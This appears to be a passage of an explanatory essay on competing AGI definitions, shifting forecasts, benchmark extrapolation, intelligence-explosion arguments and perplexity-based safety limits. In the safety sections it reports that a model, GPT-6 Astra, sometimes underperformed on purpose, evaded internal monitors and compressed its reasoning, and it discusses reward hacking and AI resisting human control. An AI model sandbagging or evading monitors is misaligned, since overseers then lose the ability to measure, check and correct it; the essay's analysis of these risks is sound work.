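One objection to focusing on AI's effects is that this only postpones the argument over definitions, because AI may need Chollet's kind of generality to produce those effects. Research consists largely of problems with no known method of solution. An AI that sped up science tenfold would also make its own training out of date ten times as fast, so a fixed store of methods would soon be inadequate.

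The objection is strong against PASTA, which has to cover all the work of research. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that AI can do an important part of that work, but physicists still find it poor at choosing questions. However, the learning does not have to happen inside one model. If AI systems could design experiments, collect the results and train their own successors every month, the whole process might keep up even if each model were a poor learner. Chollet would attribute the intelligence to the process, and its location would not matter to someone forecasting AI's effects.

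The objection is weaker against transformative AI in general. Steam engines transformed the world without learning anything, because people did the adapting. A large collection of narrow AI systems might do the same if people could reorganise work around them fast enough.

### How four forecasters moved

Well-known individuals have also brought their dates forward, though they are not forecasting the same thing.

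| Forecaster | What has to exist | Dates given |
|---|---|---|
| François Chollet, ARC Prize | AI that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person | About ten years away, later about five, then the early 2030s; sooner since Astra |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with all human cognitive abilities | In January 2026, 2031 to 2036; in May, 2029 to 2031; in October, 2028 or 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | In January 2025, 2026 or 2027 |
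| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that a developer would rather keep than all its human software engineers | Late 2029; in April 2026, mid-2028 |

Chollet's revision is the most informative for the dispute, because he has kept a demanding definition throughout. After Astra's launch, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). In February 2026 he had expected AI to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, in a forecast quoted by the forum user intenex. Astra took about seven months, which is roughly consistent with his claim.

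It is unclear how far Hassabis has changed his mind. At Davos in January he said AGI would require the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso and the physical skill of an athlete, and was five to ten years away. Four months later at Stanford he said "2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares the two statements and agrees with the earlier one. In October Hassabis shortened his estimate to two to three years. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives his definition as the full range of human cognitive abilities and does not mention athletes. If he has dropped the physical requirement, some of the change in his forecast comes from the definition rather than from faster progress.

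According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and consistency as unsolved, much the same gaps that troubled Patel.

He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This avoids contamination better than most benchmarks, since the answer did not exist in 1911. But passing requires matching one of the greatest achievements in physics, so an AI could fail and still learn faster than nearly everyone.

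Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's forecast, which concerns performance and does not mention learning. The earlier of the two years he gave is almost over, and the best public model, from his own company, still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. It therefore falls short of "almost all things", though the forecast could still come true by the later year.

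The AI Futures Project has chosen a milestone that is easier to recognise. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Suppose a company could write 100 programs a month with engineers alone, 110 with AI alone and 300 with both. It would choose the AI over the engineers, so the AI would qualify even if the engineers were still doing things it could not. The milestone could therefore arrive well before AI replaces software engineers, let alone most workers. A later update in 2026 made the group's dates slightly earlier again.

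Those dates depend heavily on a few assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Suppose the horizon has to double 16 times, from 3 hours to about 200,000, and the first doubling takes four months. The process lasts 64 months if every doubling takes four months, but only about 33 if each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first few doublings look much the same in both cases, so it is hard to tell from early data which one is happening.

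Unlike these forecasters, the investor Nathan Benaich does not define what he is forecasting. The last of nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it without a definition. Benaich marks his own predictions every year, and gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous edition. But he could call "AGI 2027" a hit or a miss on the same evidence, depending on which definition he used.

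Company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than their interest in exciting predictions might suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months. Nobody yet knows whether longer forecasts slip in the same proportion, but if they do, Amodei's "by 2027" could mean any date up to about 2033.

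### A curve through two points

A simple way to forecast AGI under the economic definition is to extend the trend in scores on a test of paid work. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 per cent in October 2025 and 41.3 per cent in November 2026. Forecasters often fit a logistic curve to such scores. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100 per cent. On this curve the odds of success, p / (1 − p), grow by the same factor every month.

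The odds were 0.025 / 0.975 = 0.0256 at the start and 0.413 / 0.587 = 0.704 at the end. They grew about 27-fold in 13 months, or by a factor of 1.29 a month. A score of 90 per cent means odds of 9, so

months still needed = ln(9 / 0.704) / ln(1.29) ≈ 10

and the index would reach 90 per cent around September 2027.

The calculation is correct, but two points cannot show that the curve is the right one. A logistic curve of this kind has two adjustable numbers, its steepness and its midpoint, so it can pass exactly through any two rising scores. A straight line through the same points reaches 90 per cent in 16 months instead of 10. An S-curve that levels off at 60 per cent also fits both points but never reaches 90 per cent. Scores could level off in this way if the remaining projects need something that current methods cannot supply.

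The choice of model matters as much as the choice of curve. Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of its rivals, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both score about 21 per cent. If 21 per cent is used as the second point, the logistic curve takes almost 20 months to reach 90 per cent. The small number of successes in 2025 matters much less. If the best agent had completed two more or two fewer projects, the forecast would still be between 9 and 11 months.

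The scores in between are a weak check on the curve, which passes through about 16 per cent in June 2026 and 25 per cent in August. The best score that summer was about 16 per cent. The fit is reasonable, though part of the rise in scores came from a stronger harness.

Even a well-fitted curve would forecast only the score on 240 projects chosen in 2025. Those projects leave out much paid work, and developers can train their models for them. The projects that the best model still fails may also be harder than the ones it has passed.

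Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster than extrapolation predicted. The best score went from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 99.9 per cent in September. In July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent three months after GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, The Algorithmic Bridge remarked that extending the line would put a near-perfect score at the end of the year. A logistic curve through those two scores gives a similar date, reaching 90 per cent a little under five months after Sol's result. Astra scored 99.9 per cent only two months after it.

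However, that was with OpenAI's own memory features. On the standard harness, the curve gives about 38 per cent for September, when Astra scored 62.7, and about 80 for November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 80. The extrapolation was therefore months too slow on one harness but nearly exact on the other.

Flat trends in benchmark scores mislead people too. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the scores of successive GPT models on ARC-AGI-2 would mostly form a flat line on a chart. A later GPT model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 95.8 per cent.

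Scores on ARC-AGI-3 appear to jump from very low to very high rather than rise gradually. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, where the leading models score above 97. This suggests that the games depend on the same abilities, and that once a model can explore a game and keep track of what it has found, it can finish nearly all of them.

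Freelance projects may or may not be like that. If most of the remaining failures have a common cause, such as poor checking of visual work, one improvement could raise the Remote Labor Index score from 41 to 90 per cent well within ten months. If an architect's drawings, an animator's timing and a composer's mix each fail for a different reason, progress will be slower. To tell which is the case, a forecaster would need to know why the agents fail at the remaining projects, which the overall score does not show.

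## How the definition changes judgements of risk

Someone who holds the skill-acquisition definition has a reason to think today's AI is fairly safe, because if it cannot cope with anything new, it cannot outwit people trying to stop it. Someone who judges AI by the work it does will assess the risk from what it can do, regardless of how it learned. Others think ability matters little until people put AI to use, and that AGI is therefore the wrong thing to watch for.

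### Whether poor generalisation makes AI safe

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, so the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people could keep it under control. Chollet opened a 2017 essay against this idea by quoting Good. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints the passage.

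The argument that LLMs generalise too poorly to cause an intelligence explosion or take control from people has three premises. The first is that a system that improves itself without limit must solve research problems that nobody has solved, and one that takes control from people must beat opponents who keep changing their tactics. The second is that a system that relies on stored methods can do neither. The third is that LLMs rely on stored methods.

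In 2017 Chollet made a broader argument. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Chollet thought that the environment, not the brain, limited human intelligence, and that most of this intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in brains. On this view, even a machine that generalised superbly would not set off an intelligence explosion.

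He also offered as evidence, in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), that none of the billions of people who have lived has, working alone, designed an intelligence greater than their own. But a long run of failures, such as the 166 years after 1859 in which nobody proved the Riemann hypothesis, is weak evidence that something is impossible. An AI company also differs from a person working alone because it can run thousands of copies of a model, which start out with much of what civilisation has written down.

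Chollet's essay relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A forum post, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a machine would only need to outperform people in this universe, which is far from random. This rebuts Chollet's argument from the theorem, but not his point about bottlenecks.

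Bottlenecks matter because research tends to get harder. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first takes a year to develop. If each new generation needs three times as much work as the last, successive generations take 1, 1.5, 2.25 years and so on, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as much work, they take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, until some physical limit stops the acceleration. Without that limit, any number of generations would fit into 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 years.

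The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about twenty times in the period they studied, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. In the example above, that increase would not prevent an explosion.

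It is less clear that a more intelligent AI would do research twice as fast. In a paper described in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that David Chalmers's well-known argument for an intelligence explosion confuses intelligence with the ability to design things. He also finds that many of Nick Bostrom's examples describe what rapid improvement would look like without giving evidence that it will happen.

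Chollet's later views are less reassuring than his essay. On the podcast Mindscape, he argued that LLMs will never be truly intelligent but that AI built in other ways might be, so the reassurance depends on which systems developers build. He now expects AGI by the early 2030s or sooner. The premise that LLMs only use stored methods is also weaker than it was in 2017, because of the proofs of 2026 and Astra's success at unfamiliar games.

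Poor generalisation can itself be dangerous, because a model might keep its skills in a new situation but stop behaving well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company cannot put a model in every situation it might meet, so it tests behaviour in a limited set and has to ask how well the results carry over to unfamiliar ones.

### Harm from what a system can do

If an attacker shuts down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer equally whether the method was memorised or new. Many people who work on AI safety therefore conclude that they should measure what a system can do and leave aside whether it is intelligent.

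OpenAI did much the same when it launched GPT-6 Astra. The company's president spoke of the AGI era, but its launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard. OpenAI did rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in those materials, the first time one of its models had reached that level under its internal safety framework. The rating means a model can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself. During testing, Astra found and used two flaws that no one had reported to the maintainers of V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's browser. OpenAI restricted the most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users.

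Astra found flaws in Google's browser that nobody had reported, so it could not have memorised them. It may still have found them with memorised methods, since security researchers have published many techniques for finding such flaws. Chollet would want to know whether Astra relied on those techniques or worked out new ones, but Google had to fix the browser in either case.

How a system works matters for predicting what it will do next. Suppose that Google redesigned the engine so that a whole class of attacks stopped working. A system with only stored methods would be harmless against the new version until its developer retrained it, while one that learns quickly might find another way in the same day. Both could have scored the same on a capability test the day before. Such tests measure present danger well but are a poor guide to how long a defence will last.

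Tests also measure only the behaviour a model shows. When OpenAI tried to provoke bad behaviour, Astra could sometimes underperform on purpose or evade internal monitors, although it broke safety rules less often overall than its predecessor. It has also learned to write its reasoning in a more compressed form, which leaves less to check.

### AI that does AI research

It is especially important to test how well models can do AI research, because an intelligence explosion would start there. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI meant a model that can do clearly specified research while people direct the work. By March 2028 OpenAI wants to have an automated researcher that sets its own questions.

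OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of launching them, and 25 per cent of writing the code that runs finished models.

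Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over to agents. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that looks finished may need substantial correction, and that agents are weak at planning experiments.

The finding most relevant to the dispute over generalisation is about who came up with the research ideas. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that Codex had identified key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring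 still credited people with all the ideas they named. This reliance on people for ideas looks like what Chollet would have expected, but it has begun to change in pretraining.

Even without original ideas, agents can speed up research a great deal. If they did a share f of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old pace, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI did half the work, research would go twice as fast, and if it did 90 per cent, ten times as fast. The remaining tenth, which might be choosing what to study, would then limit the speed. OpenAI's 46 per cent cannot be used in this formula because it is a success rate on certain tasks, not a share of all research.

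METR has directly estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. The estimate has caused a dispute over an Anthropic safety threshold for how much AI accelerates the company's research. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Claude Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards, had not crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that nobody could say so with confidence after METR's report. METR's figure was for a different internal model, but he considers the two reasonably close. Replacing "AGI" with a specific capability therefore narrows the argument, but people still have to agree on how to measure the capability and which model to count.

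### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any level of capability deserves so much attention. In December 2024, they and Ströbl argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that the link between better AI and its effects on society is "extremely weak", because the effects depend on how fast companies build products and people adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor developed the idea in two 2025 essays, *AI as Normal Technology* and *AGI is not a milestone*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked, and conclude that no gain in ability will suddenly transform the world.

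Their argument fits the modest productivity figures of 2026. The Korea Times supports a similar view with the example of the Manhattan Project, whose brilliant physicists could not have built a bomb without the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Those plants accounted for 80 per cent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the laboratory at Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4 per cent.

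But adoption can be very fast when a developer uses its own product. OpenAI's researchers could start using its agents without the company having to persuade outside customers or renegotiate contracts. OpenAI reports that before June 2026 its agents' total running time was still below the total time worked by humans. By mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, 62 per cent more than in September.

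If AI speeds up AI research, its abilities can therefore grow quickly while the rest of the economy barely changes. The comparison with Los Alamos is also less reassuring than it seems, because AI companies are already paying for their equivalent of the plants. According to the same article in The Korea Times, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend about $760 billion on capital investments in 2026.

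Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a powerful model inside a laboratory has not yet changed anything outside it, and would face the usual delays once released. That is plausible for most of AI's benefits, but much less so for an attack on a computer network, since attackers don't need customers or have to pass inspections. Their argument is therefore strongest on jobs and growth, and weakest on misuse and loss of control.

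Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a US law that would require companies to assess a model's risks before they train it and before they use it internally, as well as before they sell it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### What safety rules measure

What Microsoft was owed by contract once depended on AGI, but safety rules mostly don't use the term. Many developers have published frameworks that list dangerous capabilities in advance and specify the safeguards each one requires. One example, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Testers can ask novices to carry out a simulated series of steps, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often those with help succeed. This approach doesn't depend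 on either definition of AGI. Open Philanthropy points out that commitments that apply only once a model reaches some threshold suit people with very different beliefs about AI progress.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to defining generality. It defines a "general-purpose" model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model with fixed parameters can meet this requirement of breadth and skill without learning anything new. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer may contest the presumption.

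Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but only a rough guide to danger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that laws on advanced AI largely assume that developers make models more capable by scaling up pretraining. Developers have since found other ways to improve them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of that year's Claude models, including some that were among the best in the world.

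California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so some of the strongest models of 2026 may fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Those models may still exceed the European threshold, which is ten times lower. As training becomes more efficient, more models will fall below any fixed threshold for computing power.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that takes efficiency into account. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

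Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not trained on. At each step the tester records the probability p that the model had given to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of the perplexity, also called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

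OpenAI measures its models' perplexity on its own internal computer code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the most recent of the three. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to a probability of about 50 per cent.

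Pachocki has a good reason for proposing a safety limit based on perplexity, even though such small steps are a strange basis for one. People can test for a dangerous capability only if somebody has thought of it. He thinks better prediction has repeatedly brought abilities that nobody foresaw, so a limit on perplexity might hold back dangers that no test yet covers. But nobody can tell from a model's perplexity which abilities are coming.

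Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but objected that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. Pachocki had conceded this too. Kaplan's figures, reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, show how much this omission matters. The scores in those figures come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

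| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses, so the limit would also have missed the improvement on the first ARC test that impressed Chollet. Perplexity measures how good the underlying predictor is, but not what the model can do once it has been trained to reason through new problems.

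Pretraining still matters. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and has fallen sharply since, during the same months as the mathematical results. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually sets a lower limit on its abilities but not an upper one.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, because a single probability of zero makes the whole product zero. A subtler version would work too. Suppose that one token in a hundred contains a Z, and that a developer trains a model with a loss of 0.76 to give those tokens a probability of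 one in a million. Its loss becomes

0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.89

which is close to GPT-4's, though the model is as good as before at nearly everything. An auditor with access to the training data would probably notice this trick, but might find it hard to say whether an unusual way of dividing text into tokens was cheating or honest research.

A limit on perplexity alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that riskier, because a flawed training exercise can teach a model to pursue reward in ways nobody intended. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

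Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on benchmark scores would cover o3, but a model might underperform on purpose, as Astra sometimes did. A limit on research speed would most directly target an intelligence explosion, but it would not restrict a model that was dangerous only when used by a hacker.

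Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, still favour a limit on perplexity as one part of a larger agreement. They warn that developers would keep finding better training methods under the limit, and could recover much of the delayed progress as soon as someone lifted or broke it. They also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. No limit has been set so far. Pachocki did not say where the first one should be, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes that he did not say who would check it.

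### Risks from stored skill and from generalisation

Some dangers need hardly any generalisation. A model that has absorbed the scientific literature can help a malicious novice follow a known recipe, and one that has stored thousands of hacking techniques can try them all on every badly maintained computer in a country. Developers can reduce these risks by removing dangerous documents from the training data, making the model refuse certain requests and repairing known weaknesses.

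In Anthropic's biological tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 showed stored skill but weaker judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that in one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. A safety team that looked only for original science would miss most of the help the model gave.

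Other dangers do grow with generalisation. To keep control while people resisted, a system would have to adapt each time they cut off its access, changed their passwords or set another AI to watch it. Fast learning would also weaken the safeguards that work against stored skill. If a developer removed all virology from the training data, a system that learned as efficiently as an expert could learn much of it from a few textbooks a user supplied. Tests like ARC-AGI-3 are therefore useful to people who worry about loss of control, whatever they think of the term AGI.

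Another danger is greatest when a system is highly skilled but generalises poorly. Such a system might run a power grid faultlessly for five years, by which time the operators who could have taken over have retired. If a storm then brings down lines in a pattern that nobody simulated, the system might apply a stored method that makes the blackout worse. It would have passed every test of capability, and it would never have tried to take control, because people had already given it control.
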